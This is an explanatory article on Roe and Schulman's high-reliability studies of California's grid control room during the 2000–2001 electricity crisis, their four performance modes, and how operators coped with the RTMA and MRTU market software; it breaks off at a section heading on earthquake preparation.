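# Roe and Schulman's research on grid control rooms and its use for overseeing AI in critical infrastructure

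## California's electricity crisis and the study of its control room, 1998 to 2001

Emery Roe and Paul Schulman study how organizations keep essential services running. In 2001, a year of emergencies and rolling blackouts, they began studying the control room of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) with Michel van Eeten and Mark de Bruijne of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. CAISO has balanced supply and demand on most of California's high-voltage grid since 1998. Their central claim is that the grid kept running because skilled operators managed, minute by minute, conditions that its designers and market planners had not foreseen. That claim now bears on how far people in such a room could oversee artificial intelligence (AI) if it took over part of their work.

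### Keeping a grid in balance

Grid operators in 2001 had few ways to store electricity, and customers barely changed their use when wholesale prices moved. Generators therefore had to match consumption almost exactly at every moment. The Cato Institute's *Electricity Restructuring* gives this combination as the reason electricity proved much harder to turn into a market than natural gas or air travel.

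When demand for electricity exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls and generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Report on Wholesale Electric Generation Investigation* (2002), this can lead to uncontrolled blackouts and damaged equipment throughout the western grid. To prevent that, operators keep some generating capacity in reserve. If the reserve runs too low, they shed load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied. In a rolling blackout, the cut moves from one area to the next.

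People make these adjustments in the control room. Schulman and Roe, in *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability* (2017), list the main ones for a grid: dispatchers order plants to raise or lower their output, call reserve generators on or off, and reroute power around a congested line. They call what an operator can adjust this way control variables, and stress how quickly these can change, since one instruction can soon undo another. The shift manager decides whether to cut customers off and usually has no time to consult anybody, according to RenewEconomy's *Who turned off the lights in California?*, an account of blackouts in August 2020.

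### How restructuring created CAISO

Until the late 1990s, most Californians got their electricity from one of three investor-owned utilities: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric. Each owned power plants, ran the lines and sold the electricity. A utility that ran short could order its own plants to produce more.

In September 1996 California enacted AB 1890, which opened this arrangement to competition. The utilities sold many of their plants to independent companies. By the time of the crisis, five of these companies (Duke, Dynegy, Mirant, Reliant and AES/Williams) held 38 percent of the capacity on CAISO's system by CPUC's count, or nearly 17,000 of roughly 45,000 megawatts. (A megawatt supplies very roughly 750 homes.) The utilities kept the local wires and most of the retail customers. A new California Power Exchange ran the main wholesale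 auction, and CAISO took over the high-voltage lines. Both began operating on 31 March 1998.

CAISO therefore had to keep the grid in balance without owning any large power plants. It could buy power, ask for it and, in an emergency, order plants to supply it, but the plants belonged to companies that earned more when power was scarce.

### Two theories that predicted trouble

Roe and Schulman brought two bodies of theory to their study of CAISO. One was normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are a normal product of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however good their staff. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next with little time or slack in between.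 *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

The other was research on high reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous technical systems for long periods without the catastrophes they are meant to prevent. Karlene Roberts, who tells the history of this research in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, began it at Berkeley in the mid-1980s with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. They looked for organizations that seemed likely to fail but had not, while other researchers studied disasters. They chose the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and PG&E's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

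The group found that staff at these sites followed the chain of command in routine periods, but in emergencies whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank. Staff trained continuously. They sent critical information by several channels at once (a carrier used twenty kinds of communication device), and on carriers a second crew member watched the first. Rochlin later drew up criteria for high-reliability organizations (HROs). An HRO cannot trade a little safety for a little more output, and it is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error because the first error may be catastrophic.

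Those criteria rest on a strict standard, the precluded event, which is a failure that the organization holds must never happen, whatever its estimated probability. A release of radioactive material is the usual example. Schulman and Roe, in work that Roberts summarizes, distinguish precluded events from inevitable ones such as power outages, where the aim is quick recovery, and from avoidable ones such as foreseeable errors. On a grid, the closest thing to a precluded event is an uncontrolled, cascading blackout. Operators who order a rolling blackout accept a smaller failure to prevent a cascading one.

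A nuclear plant can operate to such a standard partly because its conditions vary so little. According to Schulman and Roe, guards and gates keep its surroundings stable, it runs at a steady output instead of following demand, and regulation shields it from market pressure. With these steady inputs, staff can follow tested procedures that yield steady results. A grid operator lacks this protection and must deal with fires, weather and daily swings in demand, and after 1998 also with the behavior of traders.

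On either theory, restructuring should have made California's electricity supply less reliable, because it made the system more complex and removed the central command and stable inputs that HRO researchers thought necessary. In *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004) asked how organizations with competing interests provide a highly reliable service when nobody has ongoing command and control and conditions keep changing.

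### The crisis of 2000 and 2001

Wholesale electricity prices, which had averaged $25 to $40 per megawatt-hour, began a sustained rise in May 2000 and reached as much as $1,500 in December. On 14 June 2000 CAISO cut 100 megawatts in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because of a local transmission problem, although the state as a whole had enough capacity. The crisis was worst in the cooler months that followed, when Californians normally use much less power.

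CAISO declared a Stage 2 emergency when it expected its reserves to fall below 5 percent, and a Stage 3 emergency when it expected them to fall below roughly 2 percent. It declared its first Stage 3 emergency on 7 December 2000. CAISO's *Grid Emergencies History Report* (2025) lists 70 Stage 1, 65 Stage 2 and 38 Stage 3 emergencies for 2001. A Stage 3 emergency was in force on all 32 days from 16 January to 16 February that year.

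On 38 days between November 2000 and May 2001, CAISO cut power to "interruptible" customers, mostly large businesses that had accepted this risk in return for lower rates. On seven of those days it also cut power to "firm" customers, the households and businesses that had no such agreement.

| Date in 2001 | Peak demand (MW) | Interruptible load cut (MW) | Firm load cut (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | 29,727 | 841 | 500 |
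| 18 January | 29,537 | 927 | 1,000 |
| 21 January | 27,657 | 234 | 101 |
| 19 March | 29,476 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 20 March | 29,691 | 189 | 500 |
| 7 May | 33,446 | 863 | 300 |
| 8 May | 34,455 | 938 | 400 |

These figures, from CAISO's record, are approximate, but they show how odd the shortage was. On 1 August 2000 the grid had carried a peak of 45,281 megawatts without cutting off any firm customers, but in January it could not carry two thirds of that load.

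Much of the missing power was in plants that were not running. The CPUC found that an average of 35 percent of the five companies' capacity was out of service during the hours of blackouts and interruptions, and nearly half on 7 December. It calculated that the companies could have prevented all four days of blackouts in Southern California and 65 percent of the blackout hours in the north by producing all the power they had available. The commission was not neutral, since it was pressing federal regulators for tighter rules on these companies, but its method favored them by treating every outage they reported as genuine.

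The market also failed financially. In January 2001 the state's water department began buying electricity and the Power Exchange shut down. The exchange went bankrupt in March. PBS (2001) reported that by then the utilities put their losses from high wholesale prices at $13 billion. EC&M's *Californians Facing Power-Strapped Summer* reported that PG&E filed for bankruptcy on 6 April. On 19 June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered generators to offer all their available power at no more than $92 per megawatt-hour. Prices fell, and the outages almost stopped.

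### What operators faced on a bad day

On Tuesday 9 January, CAISO declared a Stage 1 emergency at 6:45 a.m., with reserves below 7 percent and demand still to peak at 32,322 megawatts that evening. CAISO's *Morning Begins with Stage One Electrical Emergency* (2001) attributes the emergency to a combination of plant outages, low imports and transmission limits. The emergency had reached Stage 2 by 5:15 p.m., and CAISO interrupted 1,131 megawatts of business load that day.

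Reserves were so low that even small faults mattered. Early on 26 January, one generating unit in Northern California tripped offline, removing 260 megawatts, less than 1 percent of that day's expected peak. At 4:30 a.m., CAISO declared the highest stage of emergency, effective until midnight, according to its *Stage Three Electrical Emergency Declared* (2001).

Dispatchers also could not count on generators to obey orders. CPUC found that generators declined automated instructions to produce power, responded late, and argued with CAISO's operators over price and terms during the shortage. Some offered power only at the last minute, outside the regular markets. These offers helped avert outages but disrupted the operators' work.

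Extra power was also no use if the lines could not carry it. Path 15, a crucial link between the north and south of the state, ran close to its limits until mid-February. Those limits allow for the sudden loss of two large generators or lines, and operators had to correct any overload within minutes. They generally kept the flow somewhat below the limit to leave room for surprises. Operators used their judgment to decide how far below, and CAISO kept no record of these decisions. The commission's analysts therefore had to assume a margin of 200 megawatts. They found that assuming 50 or 600 instead made little difference to their results.

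### How well the lights stayed on

De Bruijne and van Eeten, two members of the research team, argue in *Systems that Should Have Failed* that the crisis did surprisingly little damage to supply. In total, the blackouts cut no more than one hour's worth of electricity for every home in the state, which they place within the range of the utilities' ordinary performance before restructuring.

Some of their other figures need correcting. They report blackouts on eight days, but official records show seven in 2001; they may also be counting June 2000. They report 125 days of Stage 3 emergencies, but CAISO recorded 38 in 2001 and one in December 2000, which matches the regulator's count of 39.

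The statewide average also obscures how widespread the disruption was. Blackouts affected about half of PG&E's firm customers and about a third of everyone the three utilities served. A measure of blackouts also excludes the large businesses that lost power day after day. De Bruijne and van Eeten themselves report more overloaded lines and more violations of operating standards, signs that the grid was running closer to failure than before. Roe and Schulman define high reliability as the safe and continuous provision of a critical service, even in turbulent times. By that definition, the seven blackout days were lapses, although CAISO prevented an uncontrolled collapse throughout the crisis.

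It is harder to say how much credit the operators deserve. Cutting power to interruptible customers covered part of the shortage. From mid-December to early February, federal orders required generators to supply power at CAISO's request, and the state bought electricity when the utilities no longer could. Outage statistics cannot separate the effects of these measures from those of skill in the control room. If the records left out decisions as important as the margin on Path 15, they would not settle the question either, and someone would have had to observe the operators in person.

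### The study

The case study in Roe and Schulman's *High Reliability Management* (2008) runs from 2001 to 2006, so it covers the crisis as seen from inside the control room and the calmer but still difficult period after it. De Bruijne's doctoral thesis, *Networked reliability* (2006), reconstructs CAISO's operations through restructuring and the crisis. Its other case is a Dutch mobile telephone company.

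The researchers interviewed staff and observed them at work. De Bruijne and van Eeten count over 130 interviews, along with extensive observation in control rooms. The interview total includes the group's studies of water systems and telephone networks as well as electricity, so the number at CAISO alone was smaller.

This was close to the method of the first HRO studies. Roberts and her colleagues had relied on intensive case studies because questionnaires are of little use to researchers who do not yet know what goes on in an organization. Roberts concedes that researchers across the field mostly pick organizations they already believe are reliable, or think should be, which is a known weakness of the method. CAISO was less open to this criticism than an aircraft carrier, since both theories gave reasons to expect it to do badly.

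La Porte, who was not an outsider but one of the founders of HRO research, praised the book for its "remarkable, sustained access" to the institution. Perrow, who had more reason to be skeptical, called it the most intensive case study to date of a large electricity grid. He endorsed the case study and its account of the different phases of operation, but that does not mean he agreed that good operators can keep a complex, tightly coupled system from failing.

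## How operators kept the grid within limits: the account of 2005 to 2011

Roe and Schulman's explanation of CAISO's record builds on the contrast between a sheltered nuclear plant and an exposed grid. They distinguish three kinds of variance. Input variance is how much conditions outside the control room fluctuate, such as when demand jumps or a generator is lost. Process variance is how much operators change their methods from one hour to the next. Output variance is how much the service fluctuates, which both kinds of organization try to keep low.

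| | Input variance | Process variance | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | Low | Low | Low |
| Grid control room | High | High | Low |

Fixed routines are enough for a nuclear plant because its inputs are steady, but on a grid they would pass disturbances on to customers. In *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability*, which first appeared in 2011, Schulman and Roe apply the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle of "requisite variety", under which a controller's responses must be as varied as the disturbances it faces. If ten kinds of disturbance each need a different remedy and operators have only seven remedies, the other three kinds will reach customers. Roe and Schulman call matching responses to disturbances in this way high reliability management.

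De Bruijne and van Eeten, describing the same change, write that after restructuring many procedures for running these systems no longer worked, and operators relied more on experience, improvisation and informal deals. They conclude that it became more important to teach operators when not to follow procedure.

### Bandwidths

Output variance can be low but never zero, because a grid is never perfectly in balance. Operators therefore aim to keep the grid within a tolerable range, the "bandwidth" in the title of *High-reliability bandwidth management in large technical systems* (Roe, Schulman and colleagues, 2005). Regulators set some of these ranges. Others are informal, as when a control room keeps more reserve than the rules require.

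Control Performance Standard 2 (CPS2), one of the official ranges, required a grid operator to keep its average imbalance within a set limit in at least 90 percent of the ten-minute periods in a month. A 30-day month has 4,320 such periods, so an operator could miss the limit 432 times and still pass. CAISO's monthly scores for 2006 ranged from 91.45 percent in June, or about 370 misses, to 96.68 percent in September, or about 140 (CAISO 2007). Customers would have noticed few, if any, of these misses. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman 2015) accordingly defines high reliability as bounded fluctuation rather than the absence of fluctuation.

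### Four performance modes

How operators stay within the bandwidth depends on two conditions, volatility and option variety. Volatility is the extent to which they face threats to the service that they cannot predict or control. Option variety is the range of resources and strategies they can respond with. It is high when the grid has more resources than regulators require, and low when it has fewer.

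Roe and Schulman combined these conditions into four performance modes in their 2008 book. *Making the Most of Mess* (Roe 2013) restates the scheme and gives each mode's main risk. The 2011 article also places the just-for-now mode where stability is low and options are few.

| | Low volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|
| **Many options** | **Just-in-case:** ample reserves stand ready. Risk: complacency | **Just-in-time:** operators put together a response as events unfold. Risk: misjudgment under pressure |
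| **Few options** | **Just-this-way:** operators impose a single emergency plan. Risk: somebody does not comply | **Just-for-now:** operators get by on quick fixes. Risk: a fix makes the next problem worse |

Roe renames the second mode "just-on-time", to keep it apart from just-in-time manufacturing, which can discourage the flexibility he has in mind.

Just-this-way, the mode of declared emergencies and rolling blackouts, counts as low volatility because operators force volatility down. With no other options left, they take command of the network and cut demand, and the plan works only if everyone follows it.

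Just-for-now is the mode operators most want to get out of. They may ask a plant to put off maintenance for a few hours, or keep tired staff at work, and each fix can leave them with one less option later. Operators and managers told the researchers how much they disliked this mode. Some had to commit an official violation to avoid a more serious error. Roe adds that professionals who spend too long firefighting lose their skills.

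He argues that a reliable control room needs all four modes and the ability to move between them as conditions change. He also concedes that the boundaries between the modes are not sharp, which matters for anyone testing the scheme.

### A fictional afternoon

The following example and its figures are invented. Suppose it is a hot August day and regulators require 2,500 megawatts of reserve.

| Time | Event | Supply available (MW) | Demand (MW) | Margin (MW) | Mode |
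|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | None | 44,000 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Just-in-case |
| 2 p.m. | A 1,500 MW plant fails | 42,500 | 38,000 | 4,500 | Just-in-time |
| 4 p.m. | A fire cuts off 2,000 MW of generation | 40,500 | 39,500 | 1,000 | Just-for-now |
| 5 p.m. | A 600 MW unit fails | 39,900 | 40,000 | −100 | Just-this-way |

At noon, demand is following the forecast and the control room has three times the reserve it needs. The danger is that nobody checks whether all 8,000 megawatts of that reserve would be available if operators called on it.

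By 2 p.m. a plant has failed and demand is running ahead of the forecast. The reserve margin still looks comfortable, but some of it is behind a congested line and some comes from hydroelectric plants with limited water. Dispatchers find a combination of resources that will work for the next ten minutes, then find another for the ten minutes after that.

The fire at 4 p.m. leaves the margin well below the requirement, even after operators cut off interruptible customers. One 600-megawatt unit has a leaking boiler tube, and its owner wants to shut it down, but the operators persuade the owner to keep it running until 8 p.m. The decision is reasonable because the margin would be only 400 megawatts without the unit, but more than half of the margin now depends on a faulty machine.

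The unit fails at 5 p.m., and supply falls 100 megawatts short. The shift manager orders the utilities to cut off 1,000 megawatts of firm customers in rotation. Demand drops to 39,000 megawatts, which restores a margin of 900 megawatts. From this point everyone on the network must follow a single plan and may not trade or bargain to avoid it.

### How reliability professionals think

Moving between modes like this requires what Roe and Schulman call reliability professionals. Schulman describes them as people, usually in teams, who combine formal knowledge with experience and consider the system beyond their own task. They also tie their identity to keeping the system running.

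Roe explains the operators' thinking with a framework that Schulman first developed. Its two dimensions are the kind of knowledge people use and how much of the system they consider. At one extreme, designers apply formal principles to the whole system, while at the other, a person facing a single incident reacts from experience. Neither is enough for reliability, because designers cannot foresee every case and a person absorbed in one incident loses sight of the rest of the grid.

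Reliability professionals work between these extremes and combine two skills. The first is pattern recognition, the ability to tell what the system as a whole is doing because they have seen many incidents. The second is scenario formulation, in which they adapt formal principles to a particular case and work out in advance what could go wrong and how they would respond. They then have to use both skills to decide what to do while there is still time to act.

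The margin that CAISO's operators kept on Path 15 during the crisis is a plausible example. Operators who had watched the line on many similar days would have known how its flow tended to drift, and they could have worked out what losing a particular generator would do on a given afternoon. Neither the official limit nor a general feel for the line would have been enough for them to decide how much room to leave.

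Schulman and Roe connect these skills with the psychologist Gary Klein's research on experts, who often recognize a situation as a familiar type and act without comparing alternatives. They also cite Klein and Daniel Kahneman's condition that such intuition is trustworthy only where the cues people see have a stable relationship to what is happening. When that relationship breaks down, experienced operators can be confident but wrong. Schulman and Roe treat the breakdown itself as a signal of crisis.

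Roe and Schulman call the conditions that operators understand well enough to manage their "domain of competence". In some industries, operators can stop the operation when they near the edge of this domain. Schulman (2021) reports that nuclear operators have shut down reactors because they were uncertain of the reactor's condition, and that an air traffic controller who declares "I find myself in unstudied conditions" can close a sector of airspace. Grid operators can at most cut off some customers, because shutting down the grid is the failure they are trying to prevent.

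### When a crisis begins

In the crisis cycle described in the 2011 article, operators start within their bandwidth, relying on these skills. They enter a crisis when they meet or foresee conditions in which they can no longer recognize patterns or prepare workable scenarios. Beyond that point they may be unable to estimate how likely or serious a failure is, and eventually they may not know what the hazards are.

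Schulman and Roe therefore count two "zero points", one when the public loses service and one when the operators run out of options, which may happen earlier. In the fictional example, the operators are in trouble by 4 p.m., an hour before any household loses power.

During recovery, operators may already be regaining options while the public's attention is still on the outage. They also work differently, applying basic engineering principles to one small part of the system. After a recovery exercise, a shift manager said he had "never stared so hard at such a small piece" of transmission line. Setbacks are common in this phase, and senior managers may hear of them only afterwards. The cycle ends in a "new normal", in which operators have added patterns and scenarios to their repertoire.

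This timing matters for politicians and executives, who tend to step in late and can get in the way. After the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, the director of PG&E's distribution unit explained its successful recovery by saying that "mainly we supervisors just stayed the hell out of the way." During the electricity crisis, the CPUC considered taking over the power to declare a state of emergency. Every control room operator the researchers asked saw this as a threat to just-this-way operation, because operators might lose options they needed. The commission did not adopt the change.

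Schulman and Roe propose judging crisis leaders by whether they protect the control room's ability to think and act. Investigators could check whether communication channels kept working and interview the team afterwards, but they think the best evidence comes from talking to operators during the crisis. This is sensible guidance for a governor or a chief executive, but it is biased as a measure because operators would be the main witnesses on whether their bosses had given them enough freedom.

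### How well the theory stands up

Measurement could reduce that dependence on what operators say. The 2008 book includes formal indicators of how effectively operators solve problems. Roe and Schulman derived them from data that control rooms routinely keep on their actions and the consequences. Their 2011 article cites this work as quantitative research on how the capacity to manage crises fluctuates, but it reports none of the results, so the article's case for the crisis cycle still rests on observation and interviews.

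A direct test of the four modes would measure volatility and options hour by hour, without looking at the outcomes, and then check whether operators left their bandwidth more often in just-for-now than in the other modes. CPS2 alone would not be an adequate indicator, because it records imbalance and cutting off customers restores balance, so a control room could score well in a month of rolling blackouts.

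Without independent measurement, the theory risks becoming circular. An analyst who knows whether the lights stayed on can use that outcome to decide whether operators had enough options or had left their domain of competence. Roe comes close to this when he applies the scheme to the financial crash of 2008, inferring that traders and bankers had not been managing reliably, "or else they wouldn't have ended up where they did." He may be right about the bankers, but he judges their management by its outcome, and testing a theory of how management affects outcomes requires assessing the two separately.

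Evidence from beyond CAISO is limited. De Bruijne and van Eeten report a similar record at the Dutch mobile operator KPN Mobile between 1996 and 2001. Its customers increased sevenfold and its services sixfold, while the share of calls that went through rose steadily and incidents affecting customers grew by only half. This suggests that the pattern is not limited to CAISO, but the evidence comes from the same research group, and a telephone network that drops some calls tolerates failures much better than a grid that can collapse. De Bruijne concluded from the two cases that reliability increasingly depended on control rooms working in real time. He had no control room that failed under the same pressures to compare them with, though such a case would best show whether skill made the difference.

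Researchers who study disasters have few events and many possible causes. Schulman and Roe respond that a control room that manages within bandwidths has many smaller failures, which matter to its managers even when the public never hears of them, and that researchers can use these as additional cases. Hundreds of missed limits in a month could show what tends to precede trouble at CAISO, but not whether another grid with different staff and rules would behave the same way, because CAISO is still a single case for that question.

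Roe and Schulman also deny that a control room is enough to ensure reliability, or that their approach suits every crisis or every infrastructure. These limits make the theory more believable but also harder to refute, since a failure in a well-run control room would not count against it.

A more basic objection, in the spirit of Perrow, is that some failures in complex systems cannot be foreseen, so no stock of patterns and scenarios will cover them. Schulman replies that operators can manage much uncertainty by asking which errors it might lead them into, and by treating the loss of predictability as a warning. He adds that unknowable hazards seldom cause major accidents. He argues that at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Deepwater Horizon, people knew or should have known what mattered, but those who could act either did not receive the information or disregarded it. This is a fair account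 of those accidents, though hindsight makes it easy to pick out the one warning that mattered from the many that did not. Schulman also accepts that the approach needs a technology that people understand well, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as a case where reliability may not be a usable standard.

The most important practical objection is that skilled operators can hide a bad design. De Bruijne and van Eeten say that one thing that helped the organizations cope was "the gradual redefinition of reliability norms" to fit the new conditions. They regard this as adaptation, and some of it surely was. But if success means staying within the bandwidth, and people under pressure can widen it, then part of the success may come from a lower standard.

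Roe sees a danger in operators performing well. When they keep a service going despite cuts to staff and budgets, the people who benefit are the least likely to learn that it needed rescuing. Each day this continues, he writes, executives and politicians feel free to try something riskier.

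## New market software and connected infrastructures, 2004 to 2025

In October 2004 CAISO switched to the Real-Time Market Application (RTMA), a program that took over much of its dispatchers' work. Every five minutes RTMA compared generators' bids with its own forecast of demand and issued the cheapest set of instructions that would balance the grid. Its calculations covered the next two hours and allowed for how fast each plant could change its output. Before RTMA, dispatchers estimated the coming imbalance ten minutes at a time and passed the figure to a colleague, who chose which plants to use.

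RTMA left dispatchers one main way to intervene. If they thought its demand forecast was wrong, they could add or subtract megawatts, an adjustment CAISO called "load bias". A bias of plus 100 made the software buy power for 100 megawatts more demand than it had forecast.

### Correcting the forecast

Schulman described the results in his 2015 talk at NASA. Some early errors were obvious. In one case RTMA dispatched 5 million megawatts, more than a hundred times the peak demand on CAISO's grid. Later errors were harder to detect, and operators could no longer follow the logic of some instructions. Operators biased the load forecast to change what RTMA dispatched, and software engineers then used these workarounds to tune the program.

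The workaround, load bias, was also an official feature with a limit on its use. According to CAISO's *Real Time Market Performance* (2006), a review by its in-house market monitors, managers wanted dispatchers to use it in no more than 40 percent of intervals. Dispatchers used it far more often in the first few months. Over 2005, RTMA's first full year, they used it to correct the forecast in about 42 percent of intervals.

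Some corrections did not point to a fault, such as when dispatchers used the bias to prepare for large water pumps switching on or off. In other cases, dispatchers might know that a power line had failed before the software registered it, or that a plant had a temporary limit the software did not model.

The monitors estimated how much the corrections helped. CAISO keeps some generators under automatic control to absorb small imbalances, and these work best near a preferred output, with room to move up or down. When dispatchers raised the forecast, these generators were on average 126 megawatts from their preferred output, compared with an estimated 234 without the correction. When dispatchers lowered the forecast, the average was 127 megawatts, compared with an estimated 316. The estimates rely on the crude assumption that each megawatt of correction moved these generators by exactly one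 megawatt, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the corrections helped.

Plant owners complained instead that RTMA "whipsawed" their units, ordering them up, then down, then up again within an hour. The monitors confirmed that such reversals had become more common. Prices jumped too. In one late-evening hour in June 2005, the price fell from $159 per megawatt-hour to $71 from one five-minute interval to the next, although the need for balancing power had risen. It fell because cheaper plants had needed the first five minutes to increase their output.

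The monitors concluded that most of this volatility reflected real imbalances, which is a reasonable defense of the prices. But this did little to help owners of steam plants, because RTMA did not accurately model how slowly those plants reverse direction. CAISO indefinitely postponed its planned fines for plants that deviated from instructions, partly because some could not avoid it.

CAISO's scores on CPS2, the balancing standard, showed no clear change after RTMA was introduced. The software may have been harmless, or it may have been faulty and operators made up for its faults. The load bias figures support the second explanation, at least in part, but nobody tested it by running the grid without the operators' corrections. The monitors added that CPS2 might not capture some of RTMA's benefits, and they judged that RTMA had improved after numerous modifications.

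### Three thousand prices

On 1 April 2009, CAISO launched a much larger change, the Market Redesign and Technology Upgrade (MRTU). CAISO (2009) announced that about 3,000 pricing points, or nodes, had replaced three pricing zones. The price at each node reflected the cost of generating power and delivering it there. MRTU also restored a day-ahead market, which California had lacked since the Power Exchange closed in 2001. It added a detailed model of the network so that CAISO could find bottlenecks a day early.

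In Schulman's view, MRTU was designed to replace the operators' thinking rather than support it. Its designers turned contingencies that operators had worked out in the past into "if … then" rules. The software therefore contained many of the operators' earlier solutions but couldn't come up with new ones as the operators could.

One operator told the researchers that a difference of a single megawatt could now matter a great deal, and that this was "beyond the detectability of the operator". Another complained that MRTU "squeezes every megawatt out of the system", leaving nothing to help with unless operators cut into their reserves. At the launch, CAISO vice president Steve Berberich had praised the new systems in almost the same words, for "squeezing maximum capacity out of a transmission network". Both were probably right. The required reserves were still there, but the surplus above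 them had shrunk, and Roe and Schulman count that surplus among the operators' options.

MRTU also took up operators' attention. They had to watch the software that was supposed to free them to watch other things. Project managers had said that the control room would rise to the occasion, as it always had. One operator agreed that it did, "but with MRTU it went on too long".

Schulman also objects that CAISO introduced MRTU all at once, so it could not take back one part if that part went wrong. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) summarizes CAISO's account of its preparations in *Order Addressing MRTU Readiness Certificate* (2009). CAISO reported 18 months of market simulation and a year of operator training. It had resolved 3,250 serious software problems, with 44 still open. It also had a plan for returning to the old market, but that plan meant reversing the whole change,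 so it does not fully answer Schulman's objection. Six Southern California cities asked FERC to withhold its approval until CAISO had shown that MRTU would work. FERC accepted CAISO's assurances and let CAISO choose the launch date.

The launch went well by most published accounts. *Market Redesign and Technology Upgrade*, an article published soon afterwards, describes the changeover as "largely without incident". In CAISO's *2009 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2010), the market monitors found that real-time prices were highly volatile for two months, then settled as staff fixed the software and changed operating practices. Wholesale costs fell from $53 per megawatt-hour in 2008 to $38 in 2009, but the monitors attributed this mainly to a 56 percent drop in the price of natural gas.

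The economist Frank Wolak provides better evidence of savings in *Measuring the Benefits of Greater Spatial Granularity in Short-Term Pricing* (2011). He used hourly records from California's gas-fired plants before and after the change, along with data on their technology and fuel prices. The plants' total energy use and operating costs each fell by more than 2 percent, although the plants started up more often. That is a worthwhile saving in a market with a wholesale bill of $8.8 billion in 2009.

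When the market software did not meet a reliability need, operators could choose a plant themselves, which CAISO called "exceptional dispatch". In *New wholesale energy market outperforms expectations* (2010), CAISO reported that this happened less than 0.5 percent of the time, down from 1 to 2 percent in the first few months. This suggests that the early burden eased, but the figure doesn't include the effort of watching the software or any forecast adjustments like those dispatchers had made with RTMA. The savings Wolak measured in fuel and money could be real, and so could the operators' complaints, which were about slack and attention.

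### Where automation helps

Schulman argues that automation can make a system more reliable if the system has few control variables, needs fast action, gives fast feedback and varies little. He says it puts reliability at risk if the system has many control variables, if its inputs or state vary widely, and if predicting its behavior takes experience and judgment. Grid dispatch needs fast action, but otherwise it mostly fits the second description.

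He accepts fast machines but advises matching the speed of action to the speed of judgment. If people are too slow to prevent harm, automatic action should bring the system to safety. In other cases, designers should slow particular actions enough for operators to judge them.

Speed can also limit the damage from mistakes, because a system that issues instructions every five minutes can replace a bad one sooner than a system that issues them every ten. This works only if someone detects the error before the next instruction builds on it. The figure of 5 million megawatts was obviously wrong, but RTMA's later errors were dangerous because they could go unnoticed for that long. Schulman adds that optimizing software tends to use up the margins that absorb errors, and that operators may be unable to detect a mistake in the model itself. He suggests safety assessments when a design is 30, 60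 and 90 percent complete.

These conditions are useful warnings but hard to test. Schulman sets no threshold for "few" control variables or "high" variability. RTMA looks risky by his criteria, yet CAISO's balancing scores did not fall. Operators may have kept the risk from turning into a failure, and the load bias data offer some evidence that they did, but the risk may also have been smaller than Schulman supposed.

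### Dependence between infrastructures

Roe and Schulman (2023), in *An Interconnectivity Framework for Analyzing and Demarcating Real-Time Operations Across Critical Infrastructures*, explain why nobody can judge a control action only by what it does for one system. They use the example of an automatic shutoff valve on a water main. Shutting off the main after an earthquake seems a good task to automate, because it is simple and the valve can do it faster than a person could, but the valve may also cut off the water that firefighters need.

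They had taken up this problem in *Reliability and Risk* (2016), where they moved from studying a single control room to studying the connected infrastructures of northern California. A manager with experience of several of these infrastructures described them to the researchers as "more interconnected than we can even imagine."

Some infrastructures depend on others in one direction, as when a pumping station needs electricity and a hospital needs the water it pumps. Others depend on each other. A levee holds up the road on top of it, and repair crews use that road to reach the levee. Infrastructures can also share a control variable. Water released from a dam may drive a hydroelectric plant and then supply farms and treatment plants downstream, so an operator who changes the flow for one purpose changes it for the others.

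Roe and Schulman are most concerned with latent interconnections, which go unnoticed until a disruption makes them matter. A city whose water normally flows downhill by gravity hardly needs electricity to deliver it, but if that supply fails and the city has to pump groundwater, it needs much more. Dependence can also reverse. Customers normally depend on the grid operator for electricity, but when reserves run short, the operator depends on them to use less.

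In their example from CAISO, generators normally contribute to a common pool, and if one fails, others can replace it. When there is no spare capacity, every generator has to keep running to hold the grid in balance, so the balance depends on even the least reliable one.

Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose ten equal plants supply a grid and fail independently. Each normally has a 99 percent chance of running through the next hour. The table gives the chance of a shortage in that hour.

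| | All ten plants 99% reliable | One plant only 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Grid needs nine plants** | 0.4% | 2% |
| **Grid needs all ten** | 10% | 27% |

The faulty plant raises the chance of a shortage by less than two percentage points when there is one plant to spare, and by 17 points when there is none. The plant is the same in both cases, but everyone else depends on it when there is no spare. This is also why operators might mind losing a small surplus that an economist would regard as waste.

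The standard operators manage to can also change. If another infrastructure could cause a failure, operators cannot guarantee that it will never happen and can at best try to avoid it. The 2016 book adds a "compensable" standard, under which society tolerates a dreaded event because major safety improvements follow it, as they did after Three Mile Island. Roe and Schulman argue that in a disaster, requisite variety itself becomes the standard, so responders succeed if they can find or invent enough options to match the problems they face.

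Schulman and Roe (2018) therefore argue in *A reliability & risk framework* that analysts should establish the standard before they assess risk. The standard is what the control room is trying to achieve across the whole system, and it comes first because it determines which risks the control room has to manage.

This is hard to apply because regulators mostly oversee organizations one at a time. In a chapter that Hoyle (2018) summarizes in *Book Review*, Schulman and Roe argue that both regulators and the companies they oversee have neglected reliability across networks of organizations. They also warn that adversarial regulation can make safety management rigid.

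### Preparing for a magnitude 9 earthquake

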